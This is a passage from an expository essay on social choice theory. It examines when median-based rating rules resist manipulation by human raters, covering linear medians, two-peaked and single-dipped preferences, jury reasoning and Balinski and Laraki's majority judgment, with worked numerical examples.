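To see why, suppose there are five raters, and let *p* be the position of the ballot that decides the score when two raters are above it and three are below. To minimise squared distance, *p* should equal the average of the five ratings in the cases where this ballot decides. In those cases, the two ratings above *p* average (*p* + 10)/2 and the three below it average *p*/2. The average of all five is therefore *p*/2 + 2, which equals *p* when *p* = 4. The same calculation puts the other ballots at 2,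 6 and 8.

The calculation assumes that all ratings are equally likely, but on many sites most ratings fall in the upper half of the scale. If ratings were spread evenly between 6 and 9, the calculation would put the four ballots at 6.6, 7.2, 7.8 and 8.4. Ballots spread over the whole scale pull high scores towards the middle. With ratings of 7, 9, 9, 9 and 10, the plain median is 9 and the mean is 8.8, but the linear median is 8, which nobody reported. Jennings and colleagues report a similar result by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah that doesn't assume equally likely ratings and instead guards against the worst possible distribution.

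The linear median also needs a scale with meaningful distances between ratings, since the organisers can't place a ballot two-fifths of the way from Terrible to Great. And its score can stay the same even when every rater gives a higher rating. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 7 and 7 give a score of 4, and if they rise to 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10, the score is still 4. The plain median would rise from 0 to 1. According to Jennings and colleagues, the anonymous strategyproof rules that always rise in such cases are the ones that pick a fixed position in the order, such as the median or the second-highest rating.

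The linear median has two further advantages for a site with a growing number of raters. If two groups of raters each give an item the same score, the combined group gives it that score too. And a rater never does better by not rating than by submitting an honest rating. Organisers who chose new fixed ballots for each panel size, without a common pattern, could lose both properties.

### What the plain median gives up

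The plain median minimises the total distance between the score and the ratings. In the running example, raising the score slightly above 5 moves it away from the ratings of 2, 4 and 5 and towards only 7 and 9, so the total goes up. Lowering it also increases the total. If we judge a score by its average distance from the ratings, no rule does better than the median, so requiring strategyproofness doesn't make the score any worse.

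If large disagreements count for more than their size, strategyproofness has a cost. With squared distances, one rater who is two points from the score counts as much as four raters who are one point away. The two measures favour different rules:

| Ratings | Rule | Score | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | Median, plain or linear | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | Mean | 5.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
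| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | Plain median | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | Mean or linear median | 4 | 24 | 120 |
| 7, 9, 9, 9, 10 | Plain median | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 7, 9, 9, 9, 10 | Linear median | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 7, 9, 9, 9, 10 | Mean | 8.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The choice hardly matters for the first panel, but it matters a great deal for the second, where the plain median gives three raters the score they want and leaves two others ten points away. The theory of strategyproofness doesn't settle which measure is right, because single-peakedness only describes how each rater orders the scores, whereas both totals compare one person's dissatisfaction with another's.

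The second panel also shows that a bare majority can determine the plain median. If more than half of the raters give the same number, that number is the score, whatever the others give. Other rules in Moulin's family, such as the linear median, avoid this.

Every rule in the family ignores how far the minority's ratings are from the score. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 have the same median as 5, 5, 5, 10 and 10, although the means are 5.4 and 7. The linear median is also 5 in both cases. It depends on how many raters are above the score, but not on how far above. Any strategyproof rule must ignore this distance, because otherwise a rater could gain by exaggerating it.

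### The case for the mean

Sometimes that distance is the most useful information in the ratings. Suppose three members of a grant panel give a proposal a 7 and the other two give it a 0 because they have found a fatal error in the method. The median is 7, as it would be if those two had reported 6. The mean falls from 6.6 to 4.2, so the organisers can at least see that something is wrong.

The mean can also be more accurate than the median when there is a true value to estimate, as it was for Galton's ox. If honest raters make independent, normally distributed errors, a large panel needs about 57 per cent more members for its median to be as precise as the original panel's mean. The median can be more accurate if a few raters make very large errors.

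These arguments assume honest ratings, but the mean doesn't necessarily give absurd results without them. Suppose all the raters exaggerate and have settled on reports that none of them wants to change. Everyone who wants a score above the current mean must then be reporting 10, and everyone who wants a lower one must be reporting 0. If *k* of the *n* raters want a higher score and nobody is exactly satisfied, the mean is 10*k*/*n*, which is the position of one of the evenly spaced fixed ballots. The mean therefore equals the linear median of the honest ratings, and this also holds if some raters are exactly satisfied. The two panels that exaggerated under the mean settled at 5.0 and 6.0, which are the linear medians of their honest ratings.

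So if everyone exaggerates, the mean gives much the same result as a strategyproof rule would, although raters have to guess what the others will do and the individual ratings lose most of their meaning. The mean is harder to defend when only some raters exaggerate. In the running example, the score is 6.0 if only the rater at 7 exaggerates and 5.0 if only the rater at 2 does, so the result depends on which of them is willing to exaggerate.

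## Preferences with more than one peak

The proof that honesty is a best reply under the median relies on single-peaked preferences. Suppose a member of a grant panel would most like a proposal to score 9, but thinks a middling score is worse than a clear rejection, because middling proposals go to a second round that takes months. He likes the score less and less as it drops from 9 to 5, then more and more as it drops from 5 to 0.

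The other four members report 2, 4, 5 and 7. If he reports his ideal score of 9, the median is 5, the score he likes least. If he reports 2 instead, the median is 4, which he prefers. A rater with a single-peaked preference and the same ideal would prefer 5, the upper end of the attainable interval from 4 to 5.

The same misreport leaves him worse off if the others report 4, 5, 9 and 9. If he reports honestly, the median is 9, but if he reports 2, it is 5. His best report is 9 or more against these ratings, and 4 or less against the first set. No single report is best in both cases, so he has no dominant strategy and has to guess what the others will report, as he would under the mean.

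He does have fewer reports to consider than under the mean, because he only needs to choose between 9 and 0. If he can get a 9, he should report 9. If he can't, the best score he can get is at one end of his attainable interval, and he can reach the top end by reporting 9 or the bottom end by reporting 0. Suppose a 9 is worth ten points to him, a 4 is worth two and a 5 is worth nothing. Misreporting gains him two points against the first set of ratings and loses him ten against the second. If these are the only two possibilities, he should misreport only if he thinks the first is more than five times as likely as the second.

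His single-peaked colleagues still can't do better than to rate honestly, whatever he reports. But the score may now be lower than it would be with honest ratings, and the organisers can't tell whether this member gives a 0 because he wants the proposal rejected or because he wants to keep it out of the second round.

### Two peaks, a dip or a flat top

The grant panel member has a *two-peaked* preference. His liking has one high point at 9 and a second, lower one at 0.

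A *single-dipped* preference has one worst score, and the rater likes scores better the further they are from it on either side. For example, a columnist voting in a film poll might like 5 least because she writes about triumphs and disasters. If she likes 10 best and the others report 2, 4, 5 and 7, she can lower the median from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 10, just as the panel member could. There is no problem if the worst score is at an end of the scale, because the preference is then also single-peaked, as it is for a football fan who likes 10 best and 0 least.

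A *flat-topped*, or single-plateaued, preference has a range of scores that the rater likes equally and best. For example, a wine judge may think anything from 6 to 8 would be fair. The result still holds by the same proof, because whichever score in this range he reports, moving away from it in either direction never gives him one he likes better. Colom (1996), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Plateaued Preferences*, characterised the strategyproof rules for these preferences. Berga (2025), in *A note on strategy-proofness and single-plateaued preferences*, gave a procedure for constructing such rules step by step as the number of raters grows.

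Preferences with a flat top cause a smaller problem. Suppose two judges are equally happy with any rating from 3 to 7, and a third wants a 7. If the first two both write 3, the median is 3, although a 7 would suit them just as well and the third judge better. Either of the first two could raise the median to 7 by writing 7, but neither has a reason to.

So a rater can gain by misreporting under the plain median only if some score is worse for him than a score on each side of it. With an odd panel of three or more, any such dip is enough. Suppose his ideal is above *b*, but he prefers some lower score *a* to *b*. If half of the other raters report *a* and half report *b*, his honest report makes the median *b*, and he can change it to *a* by reporting *a*. For the panel member, this happens if the others report 4, 4, 5 and 5.

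### Options left open

Other rules in Moulin's family, which take the median of the ratings and some fixed ballots, are safe for more preferences. To identify those preferences, we need the *options left open* by a rater's report, which are all the scores that could result from it as the others' reports vary. The attainable interval instead holds the others' ratings fixed and varies the rater's own. The literature calls both of these "option sets".

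Under the plain median with at least three raters, the score can be any number on the scale whatever one rater reports, because the others could all report the same number and make it the median. Fixed ballots can narrow this range. With five raters and fixed ballots at 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, the score is 5 unless all the raters are on the same side of 5. If one rater reports 9, the score must be between 5 and 9, and if he reports 5, it is always 5.

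Suppose a general rule has *n* raters and fixed ballots *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ in ascending order, and the rater's report lies between *p*₀ and *p*ₙ. The lowest score possible given his report is the lower of that report and *p*₁, which results if everybody else reports the bottom of the scale. The highest is the higher of his report and the second-highest ballot, *p*ₙ₋₁. Every score in between is also possible.

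Arribillaga and Massó use these options to state exactly when a rule in the family is safe for a rater with one ideal score. There are two conditions, and both concern the options left open by his honest report:

- Among these options, he never prefers a score further from his ideal to a closer one on the same side.
- If the rule can produce a score outside these options, he doesn't prefer it to any option that lies between it and his ideal.

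The rater can rank the remaining pairs of scores however he likes. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, had earlier proved a similar theorem for whole-number scales and raters who are never indifferent between scores. They call the resulting set of preferences maximal because adding any other preference would make the rule manipulable.

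An example from Barberà and colleagues, restated here in terms of ratings, shows why the second condition is needed. Two people rate a film from one to four stars, and the rule takes the median of their ratings and a fixed ballot at three stars. One of them likes four stars best, then one, then two, and likes three least. If he reports four honestly, the film can only get three or four stars, and his preference over those two scores has a single peak. But if the other rater gives one star, his honest report results in three stars, his worst outcome. If he also reports one star, the film gets one star, which he prefers. Changing his report also changes which scores are possible, so his preferences over scores outside the original set matter too.

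The theorem also explains why dictatorship and constant rules are safe for every preference. Only one score is possible once a dictator has reported, or under a constant rule. For panels with unequal raters, Barberà and colleagues apply the condition separately to each stretch of the scale within which a rater can influence the score, since he can never move the score from one stretch to another.

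### The most manipulable rules in the family

Arribillaga and Massó use this result to compare rules. They call one rule at least as manipulable as another if every preference that allows a rater to gain by misreporting under the second also allows it under the first. Within Moulin's family, only the two lowest and the two highest fixed ballots affect the comparison. If neither rule is constant, the first rule is at least as manipulable as the second exactly when

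- its lowest and highest ballots enclose those of the second rule, and
- its second-lowest and second-highest ballots enclose those of the second rule.

The plain median has at least two ballots at each end of the scale, so its ballots enclose those of every other rule, which makes it among the most manipulable rules in the family. The same is true of every rule that picks a fixed position in the order, such as the second-highest rating, except the rules that pick the lowest or the highest.

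We can see how large the differences are by counting how many of the 39,916,800 possible orderings of the eleven scores each rule is safe for. For five raters, Arribillaga and Massó's condition gives these numbers:

| Rule | Fixed ballots | Options left open by a report of 9 | Orderings for which honesty is always a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0 to 10 | 1,024 |
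| Linear median | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 to 9 | 4,052 |
| 5 unless all are on the same side | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 5 to 9 | 5,035,440 |
| Lowest rating | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 to 9 | 9,864,101 |
| Always 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 only | 39,916,800 |

The linear median does slightly better than the plain median, but its advantage fades on larger panels because its outermost interior ballots move towards the ends of the scale. The third rule is safe for about an eighth of all orderings. Most of these belong to raters whose ideal score is 5, who can guarantee that score by reporting it.

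The rules that are safe from manipulation under more kinds of preferences respond less to the raters. Under the third rule, four raters who want a 9 can't move the score from 5 if the fifth wants a 4. Arribillaga and Massó find it disappointing that the median is among the most manipulable rules, but they attribute this to its sensitivity to what raters want. A rule can only be less manipulable if it leaves fewer options open.

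Once raters' preferences can have dips, one fixed ballot at each end of the scale is no longer enough to make a rule efficient. All the other fixed ballots have to be at the ends too. Suppose one rater likes 1 best, then 9, another likes 9 best, and both like 5 least. With a fixed ballot at 5, the published score is 5, although both raters would prefer 9. With an odd number of raters, the plain median is always one of their ratings, so at least one honest rater gets their ideal score, and any change would leave that rater worse off.

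### What "more manipulable" leaves out

The ranking compares sets of preferences without accounting for how common those preferences are. It also doesn't show how often someone on a panel could gain by misreporting, or how much he would gain. Most of the millions of extra orderings in the table would look absurd as opinions about a score. The grant panel member's preference is at least understandable, but he can gain by misreporting under the third rule too. If the others all report 2, his honest 9 produces a 5, while reporting 2 produces a 2, which he prefers.

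Arribillaga and Massó give an example with three raters that shows the difference between comparing preferences and comparing panels. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rule is the plain median and the other adds two fixed ballots at 5, which makes it less manipulable by their definition. Suppose two raters want a 10 and the third wants 2.5 but prefers 7.5 to 5. Under the rule with fixed ballots, the score is 5 if everyone is honest, and the third rater can raise it to 7.5 by reporting 7.5. Under the plain median, the score is 10 whatever he reports, and the other two already have the score they want, so only the rule with fixed ballots can be manipulated on this panel.

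On another panel, only the plain median can be manipulated. Suppose the ideal scores are 5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the third rater prefers 2.5 to 5. Under the plain median, he can lower the score from 5 to 2.5 by reporting 2.5, but if there are two fixed ballots at 5, he can't change the score. Neither rule is more manipulable than the other if we compare them by the panels on which somebody can gain.

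The median also does well on two other measures. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, consider a rater who knows the rule but nothing about the other ratings. A misreport that can sometimes help him is *obvious* if its best possible score is better for him than the best possible under honesty, or if its worst is better than the worst under honesty. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, they find that if an anonymous rule in the family can produce every score, it has no obvious manipulations exactly when *p*₁ is 0 or 1 and *p*ₙ₋₁ is 9 or 10.

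The plain median meets this condition with three or more raters. Whatever a rater reports, the score could still fall anywhere on the scale, so the best and worst possible scores don't change. The rule with four ballots at 5 doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a rater's ideal is 9 and he dreads a 7. Without knowing anything about his colleagues, he can see that the score could be 7 if he reports honestly but is certain to be 5 if he reports 5.

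Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, asks how many of the other ratings a rater must know before he can misreport safely. A misreport is *safe* if it might help him and can't leave him worse off than honesty, whatever the unknown ratings are. Suppose the grant panel member knows only that two colleagues have reported 2 and 4. Reporting 2 is then unsafe, because the other two might both report 9, and his misreport would change the score from 9 to 4. If he also knows that a third colleague has reported 5, the score can't be 9. Whatever the last colleague reports, the panel member's honest rating gives a score of 4 or 5, and reporting 2 gives a score he likes at least as much.

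With five raters, a rater can safely misreport under the plain median only if he knows at least three other ratings. Yoshimura shows that for an odd panel of *n* raters, a rater has to know (*n* + 1)/2 other ratings, and that no other rule in the family that is anonymous and can produce every score requires as many. Under the linear median, the lowest rating and the rule with four ballots at 5, knowing a single rating can be enough. No rule can require more than the median does if it treats raters alike, publishes any score they all agree on, and keeps its published score when another rater switches to that score.

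Yoshimura also gives an example from outside the family, a rule that keeps the score at a fixed value such as 5 unless every rater reports the same number. If there are more raters than scores, and raters are never indifferent between two scores, this rule allows manipulation in fewer situations than any other anonymous rule that uses only raters' ideal scores and can produce every score. But it is easy to exploit. If a rater who wants a 9 but prefers 8 to 5 hears that a colleague has reported 8, he knows the panel can't agree on 9, so reporting 8 can't make the result worse for him and might make it better.

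These results assume that a rater knows some ratings exactly and nothing about the rest. In practice, a rater usually has a rough idea of all of them, which may be enough to exploit the median for someone willing to take a chance. Still, the results suggest that a two-peaked rater will find the median harder to exploit than its position in the ranking implies, provided the panel keeps its ratings secret until everyone has submitted one.

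### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Despite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an organiser might still hope for a rule that can handle ordinary single-peaked raters and a few two-peaked ones.

A rule that is strategyproof even when some raters have more than one peak must also be strategyproof when every rater is single-peaked. If it treats raters alike and asks each for one number, it belongs to Moulin's family, and the organiser can choose only where to put the fixed ballots. If no single rater's report can rule out any score, the theorem on options left open implies that the rule is strategyproof only for single-peaked preferences. To accommodate any other preferences, the organiser has to let individual raters veto some scores or never publish those scores.

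Barberà and colleagues left open whether other kinds of rules could avoid this problem, and pointed to work by Berga and Serizawa as a partial answer. In *Maximal domain for strategy-proof rules with one public good*, Berga and Serizawa (2000) require only that the set of possible preferences be "minimally rich", not that it include every single-peaked preference. They show that if no individual has a veto, the only strategyproof rules are those in Moulin's wider family, which includes the rules for unequal raters. The requirement is weak enough that quadratic preferences, where raters mind an error in proportion to its square, meet it, as Berga and Serizawa note in the working-paper version. So the organiser can't avoid the problem by assuming that ordinary raters all have quadratic preferences.

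### What organisers can still do

If the organisers know where a rater's dip is, they can cut the scale there. With fixed ballots of 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10, the rule publishes the raters' median, or 5 if the median is lower. Among the scores from 5 to 10, the grant panel member likes 9 best and 5 least, with no dip in between, so honesty is again a best reply for him. But the panel can no longer give a proposal a score below 5, and another member may have a dip at 7, which this cut would not remove. Removing the reason for the dip would be better. The first member dislikes a 5 only because it leads to a second round, and if the panel chose proposals for that round in some other way, his preference might well become single-peaked.

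When all the raters have single-dipped preferences, a strategyproof rule can produce at most two different scores, according to earlier proofs cited by Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*. A panel of columnists who all want to avoid the middle could decide by majority vote whether the score is 0 or 10, but they couldn't use any score in between.

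Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues study mixed groups in which the organisers know whether each person's preferences are single-peaked or single-dipped, but not where the peak or dip is. Their motivating application is choosing locations for public facilities such as a dog park, which dog owners may want close by and people who dislike dogs may want far away. They prove that every strategyproof rule for such a group has two steps. First, the people with single-peaked preferences report their ideals, and the rule uses these to select either one outcome or two neighbouring ones. If it selects two, the people with single-dipped preferences report their worst outcomes, and the rule chooses between the two using everyone's reports.

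For example, suppose two reviewers with single-peaked preferences and three columnists with single-dipped ones rate a film in whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is the higher of the reviewers' ratings if both are 5 or less, and the lower if both are 6 or more. If one reviewer is on each side, the columnists decide by majority whether the score is 5 or 6. A reviewer who wants a 3 when the other reports 8 can't do better by lying, since reporting 6 or more would make the score at least 6. The columnists also have no reason to misreport, since they are choosing between only two scores.

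Under this rule, the columnists can never change the score by more than one step, and the theorem shows that this limit is unavoidable. If the rule can produce every decimal between the two ends of the scale, no two scores are neighbours, so people with single-dipped preferences have no influence. A strategyproof rule for a mixed group that is also efficient must be able to produce either every score or only the two ends of the scale.

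The assumption that each rater's type is known is also a strong one. A dog park committee may be able to find out who owns a dog, but a film site can't easily tell which of its users would rather see a 2 than a 5. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues report that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns if any rater might have either kind of preference.

Randomisation can help with some two-peaked preferences. Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences*, consider people whose two peaks lie on opposite sides of their own location, such as someone who wants a bus stop near home but not outside the front door. The paper gives a randomised rule under which nobody can lower their expected cost by misreporting. The rule's total cost is at most 1 + *b*/*c* times the lowest possible, where *b* is the distance from a person to a peak and *c* is the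 person's cost at a peak. The same bound holds for the cost to the worst-off person, and no rule that prevents gains from misreporting in this sense can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 for that cost. The paper also shows that no deterministic rule in a large class of reasonable rules does better than this one.

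## When raters want a score other than the one they believe right

Suppose a wine judge thinks a friend's bottle deserves a 4 but wants it to score as high as possible. His preference is single-peaked, with an ideal score of 10, so under the median he does best by reporting 10. But the organisers learn nothing about the wine from his 10, because he would have reported it whatever he thought of the bottle.

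The median collects honest ratings only from raters whose ideal score is their honest rating. Balinski and Laraki limit their claim about honest grading to judges who like the final grade less the further it is from the one they believe correct. As an example of a judge who doesn't fit this condition, they cite a judge of the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics, who tried to manipulate the outcome for reasons that had nothing to do with the skating.

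### Promoting a friend's item

No other rule would get an honest rating out of the friend either. If he cares only about the final score, he has the same preference whether he thinks the wine deserves a 4 or an 8, so he has the same reasons for choosing a report in both cases. The organisers can only limit his influence, and the median isn't always better at this than the mean. Take the five raters with honest ratings of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, for whom the median is 5 and the mean 5.4, and suppose that one of them reports 10 to help a friend:

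| Honest rating of the friend | Median after he reports 10 | Mean after he reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 5 | 5.6 |

A friend who already rated the item above the median can't raise the score. One who rated it at or below the median can raise the score to the next rating up, which is two points higher in this panel.

In a larger panel, the effect depends on how closely the other raters agree. If 10 of 101 raters are friends who report 10, the median is the 51st lowest of the other 91 ratings instead of the 46th, which would be the median without the friends. If those 91 ratings are evenly spread over the whole scale, the friends raise both the median and the mean from 5 to about 5.5. If the 91 ratings are evenly spread between 4 and 6, the mean still rises to about 5.5, but the median rises only to about 5.1.

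Balinski and Laraki consider panels where every judge wants either to raise or to lower the score. They calculate the largest share of judges who could move it the way they want, across all combinations of grades and motives. Under the mean, that share can be 100 per cent. Under the median of five ratings, it is at most three in five, because only the three lowest raters can raise the score and only the three highest can lower it. For larger panels, it approaches a half. They prove that only rules based on the middle rating, or on the two middle ratings when the number of judges is even, keep the share this low. This doesn't conflict with the table, because the share doesn't measure how far judges can move the score.

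### Getting a score over a line

A rater may care only whether the score passes a threshold. Suppose a grant panel funds every proposal that scores at least 7, and one member wants a certain proposal funded. He is equally happy with any score from 7 to 10 and equally unhappy with anything lower. Every report from 7 to 10 is a dominant strategy for him. With an odd number of members, the median reaches 7 exactly when a majority report 7 or more, so the panel is in effect voting on whether to fund the proposal.

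This motive needn't conflict with honesty. If a member wants to fund exactly the proposals he thinks deserve a 7 or more, his honest rating is always among his best reports under the median, but not always under the mean. Suppose the honest ratings are 8, 8, 8, 4 and 5. The proposal is funded under the median, which is 8, but not under the mean, which is 6.6. Any of the three members who rated it 8 could get it funded under the mean by reporting 10, which would raise the mean to 7.

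Under the median, a member still has reason to misreport if he disagrees with the organisers about where the funding line should be. If he thinks proposals deserving a 6 should also get money, he has to report at least 7 to help them get it. Someone who wants a friend's proposal funded will report 7 or more whatever he thinks it deserves. Even when members accept the line, the organisers shouldn't read much into the difference between an 8 and a 10, because a member has no reason to care which he writes.

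Balinski and Laraki describe something similar in wine competitions. Judges give points for 14 attributes on the official tasting sheet, and the sum decides whether the wine gets a gold, silver or bronze medal or none. Balinski and Laraki say there is strong evidence that judges first decide on the grade they want to give the wine and then choose points that add up to it. That grade may well be their honest opinion of the wine, but because they choose the points to produce it, it would be a mistake to treat the points as 14 separate observations.

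### Raters who only want the score to be right

Raters who only want an accurate score can also have a reason to misreport if they know their own judgement is unreliable. The standard model is about juries. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that jurors who all want the correct verdict may do better by not voting for the verdict each individually thinks more likely.

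For example, suppose a jury of three convicts only if all three vote to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and each juror independently forms an impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. A juror whose impression is of innocence thinks the defendant is probably innocent, so his honest vote is to acquit. But his vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If they are voting on their impressions, there are then two impressions of guilt and one of innocence. His impression cancels out one of theirs, and the other makes guilt 70 per cent likely. He should therefore vote to convict, since his vote makes no difference in any other case.

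If a vote to acquit counts as 0 and a vote to convict counts as 10, this jury's rule is to take the lowest rating, which is one of the strategyproof rules in Moulin's family. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that a rater knows his ideal score. This juror doesn't, because he wants the correct verdict and the other jurors have evidence about what that is.

Under majority rule, the juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their impressions then cancel out, so he should follow his own. The median on a finer scale is balanced in the same way, since a rater's report is the median when half of the others are below it and half above. But this balance doesn't make honesty a best reply if the raters also have expectations about what items usually deserve.

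Suppose the wines in a competition deserve 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a judge's impression of a wine has an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 2. The deserved scores and the errors are both normally distributed. A judge whose impression is 9 should suspect that error raised it. His best estimate of what the wine deserves is halfway between 5 and 9, so his honest rating is 7.

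If 101 such judges all rate honestly, a wine that deserves a 9 gets a median of about 7. Each judge was right to discount his own impression by half, but the median of 101 impressions is far more reliable than any single one and needs almost no discount. A judge with an impression of 9 can work out that his report of 7 is the median only if half of the other judges reported less and half reported more. In that case their impressions are balanced around 9, so the wine almost certainly deserves close to 9 and his report of 7 is too low.

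If the other 100 judges are honest, his best report is 10. Whenever their median is above 5, the wine deserves, on average, a higher score than the median, so he wants to push the score up. His impression of the wine makes this case much more likely than the opposite one. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate under the median even though he only wants an accurate score.

If all the judges reason this way, they don't all end up at 10. Suppose they want to minimise the expected squared error. There is then a way of reporting that is a best reply when everyone else uses it too:

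report = expected quality, given his own impression and given that half of the other impressions are below it and half above

For an impression of 9, this gives a report of about 7.8 on a panel of three, 8.1 on a panel of five and 8.9 on a panel of 101, so judges on the large panel should report something very close to their raw impressions. A bidder for an oil field makes a similar calculation when he estimates what the field is worth if his bid wins.

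This kind of misreporting makes the score more accurate, so organisers have little reason to discourage it. Because all the judges want the same thing, none of them has a reason to depart from a way of reporting that is best for the whole panel. But they have to settle on the same way of reporting. The judge should write 10 if the others discount their impressions and 8.9 if they reason as he does, so he has no dominant strategy. The organisers can make this easier by telling judges to report their impression of the wine in front of them without adjusting it for what wines usually get.

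### When the scores decide a ranking

The raters so far have cared about the score of one item. Many panels use scores to choose a winner, and a rater may then care more about which item wins than about the scores themselves. Suppose three people rate items A and B. One honestly gives A an 8 and B a 7, and wants A to win. The other two give A a 4 and a 6, and B a 5 and a 9.

| His report for B | Ratings of A | Median of A | Ratings of B | Median of B | Winner |
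|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | B |
| 0 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 0, 5, 9 | 5 | A |

He makes A the winner by lowering his rating of B from 7 to 0. This changes B's score from 7 to 5, so it would be a bad move if he wanted that score to be as close to 7 as possible. But he wants B to finish below A, which violates the premise that he cares only about the score of the item he is rating. Since A's median is 6, any score for B below 6 satisfies him. This is a threshold preference in which the threshold is another item's score. If the others had rated A highly enough to give it a median of 8, he could have rated B honestly and A would still have won.

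If there are only two items and he cares only about their order, giving A a 10 and B a 0 is a dominant strategy. If all the raters give their preferred item a 10 and the other a 0, the medians show only which item a majority prefers. In the example, suppose one of the other two raters gave A a 4 and B a 5, and the other gave A a 6 and B a 9. Both prefer B, so if they exaggerate too, B wins by 10 to 0. A wins only if its supporter exaggerates and neither of the other two does.

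With three items, a rater who wants to exaggerate also has to guess which items are close to winning. Suppose he likes A best, then B, then C. He should give B a 0 if its main rival is A, and a 10 if its main rival is C. Gibbard's theorem applies because there are three possible winners, so under any rule without a dictator, at least one rater will sometimes have to guess like this.

### Majority judgment

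In 2007, Balinski and Laraki proposed ranking candidates by their median grades, a method they called *majority judgment*. Each voter or judge grades every candidate on a common scale, such as Excellent to Inadequate. A candidate's *majority-grade* is the median of these grades, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins.

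Medians on a coarse scale often tie. If two candidates have the same majority-grade, the organisers remove one copy of that grade from each candidate's list and compare the medians of the remaining grades. They repeat this until the medians differ. Suppose A has grades of 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and B has 5, 6, 7, 7 and 10. Both medians are 7. After one 7 is removed from each list, the lower middle grade is 6 for both. After that 6 is removed too, A has 3, 8 and 9 and B has 5, 7 and 10, so A wins because its median is 8 and B's is 7. Two candidates remain tied only if their lists of grades are identical.

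In large elections, there is a shortcut for ranking candidates with the same majority-grade. *Electoral reform* (Laraki, 2022) illustrates it with a poll of 737 French voters before the 2012 presidential election. François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good. For Hollande, 45.05 per cent of voters gave a higher grade and 43.28 per cent a lower one. For Bayrou, the figures were 34.06 and 40.71 per cent. Hollande came first because the largest of these four groups was the one that graded him above Good.

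Balinski and Laraki call the median's guarantee on a single item's score *strategy-proof-in-grading*. A rule is *strategy-proof-in-ranking* if it also protects the order of the items. When a judge puts A above B but the final grades put B above A, he must be able neither to raise A's final grade nor to lower B's. They prove that no rule meeting their basic conditions for grading can guarantee this. The median fails in the example with three raters because the rater could lower B's grade.

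Balinski and Laraki claim a weaker property for the median, which is that it is *partially* strategy-proof-in-ranking. If a judge grades A above B but A's median is below B's, he may be able to raise A's median or lower B's, but never both. He can raise A's median only if his grade for A is at or below it, and he can lower B's median only if his grade for B is at or above it. If he could do both, his grade for A would be below his grade for B, which contradicts his putting A above B. The same argument works for any rule that picks the grade at a fixed position in the order, and Balinski and Laraki show that no other rules have this property.

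In the example with three raters, the means of A and B are also 6 and 7, but A's supporter can raise A's mean to 6.7 and lower B's to 4.7. The raters who disagree most strongly with the result also have less power under the median. A rater who has scored A above its median and B below its median can't raise A's median or lower B's.

Figure skating marks show how much this matters in a close contest. Balinski and Laraki's *Judge* reproduces the marks that nine judges gave the six leading men in the short programme of the 2001 Four Continents Championships. The organisers used the marks only to get each judge's ranking of the skaters, but we can also take their mean or median. Takeshi Honda is ahead of Yamato Tamura either way, with a median of 10.8 to Tamura's 10.7 and a mean of 10.72 to 10.64. Yet five of the nine judges marked Tamura higher. Any one of those five could have put Tamura ahead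 under the mean by changing his own marks, but only two could have done so under majority judgment. One of those two gave Tamura 11.0 and Honda 10.8. If he had cut Honda's mark to 10.0, Honda's median would have dropped to 10.7 and the tie-break would have favoured Tamura.

Majority judgment therefore makes manipulation harder in this case, but two out of five is still a lot. When the medians are a tenth of a point apart, a judge can change the order with only a little influence over a grade.

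### The critics and the replies

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, were among the first to criticise majority judgment as a way of electing a candidate. Laraki groups their objections and those of several other critics under two main headings. First, the method may reject a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. Second, a voter may get a better result by not voting, which is known as the *no-show paradox*.

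The skaters already illustrate the first objection, since a majority of the judges preferred Tamura to Honda. The majority can be much larger. Suppose five people rate two candidates:

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9 | 7 |
| One | 5 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 1 |

Four of the five voters prefer A by two points each, but B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5. Both medians are the grades given by the one voter who prefers B.

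Laraki replies that majority preference is a poor standard even for two candidates, because of what he calls the *domination paradox*. Suppose 40 per cent of voters think A is Excellent, 36 per cent Acceptable and 24 per cent Inadequate, while the figures for B are 36, 34 and 30 per cent. A has more good grades and fewer bad ones. But the grades can be distributed among the voters in such a way that 60 per cent of them prefer B:

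| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

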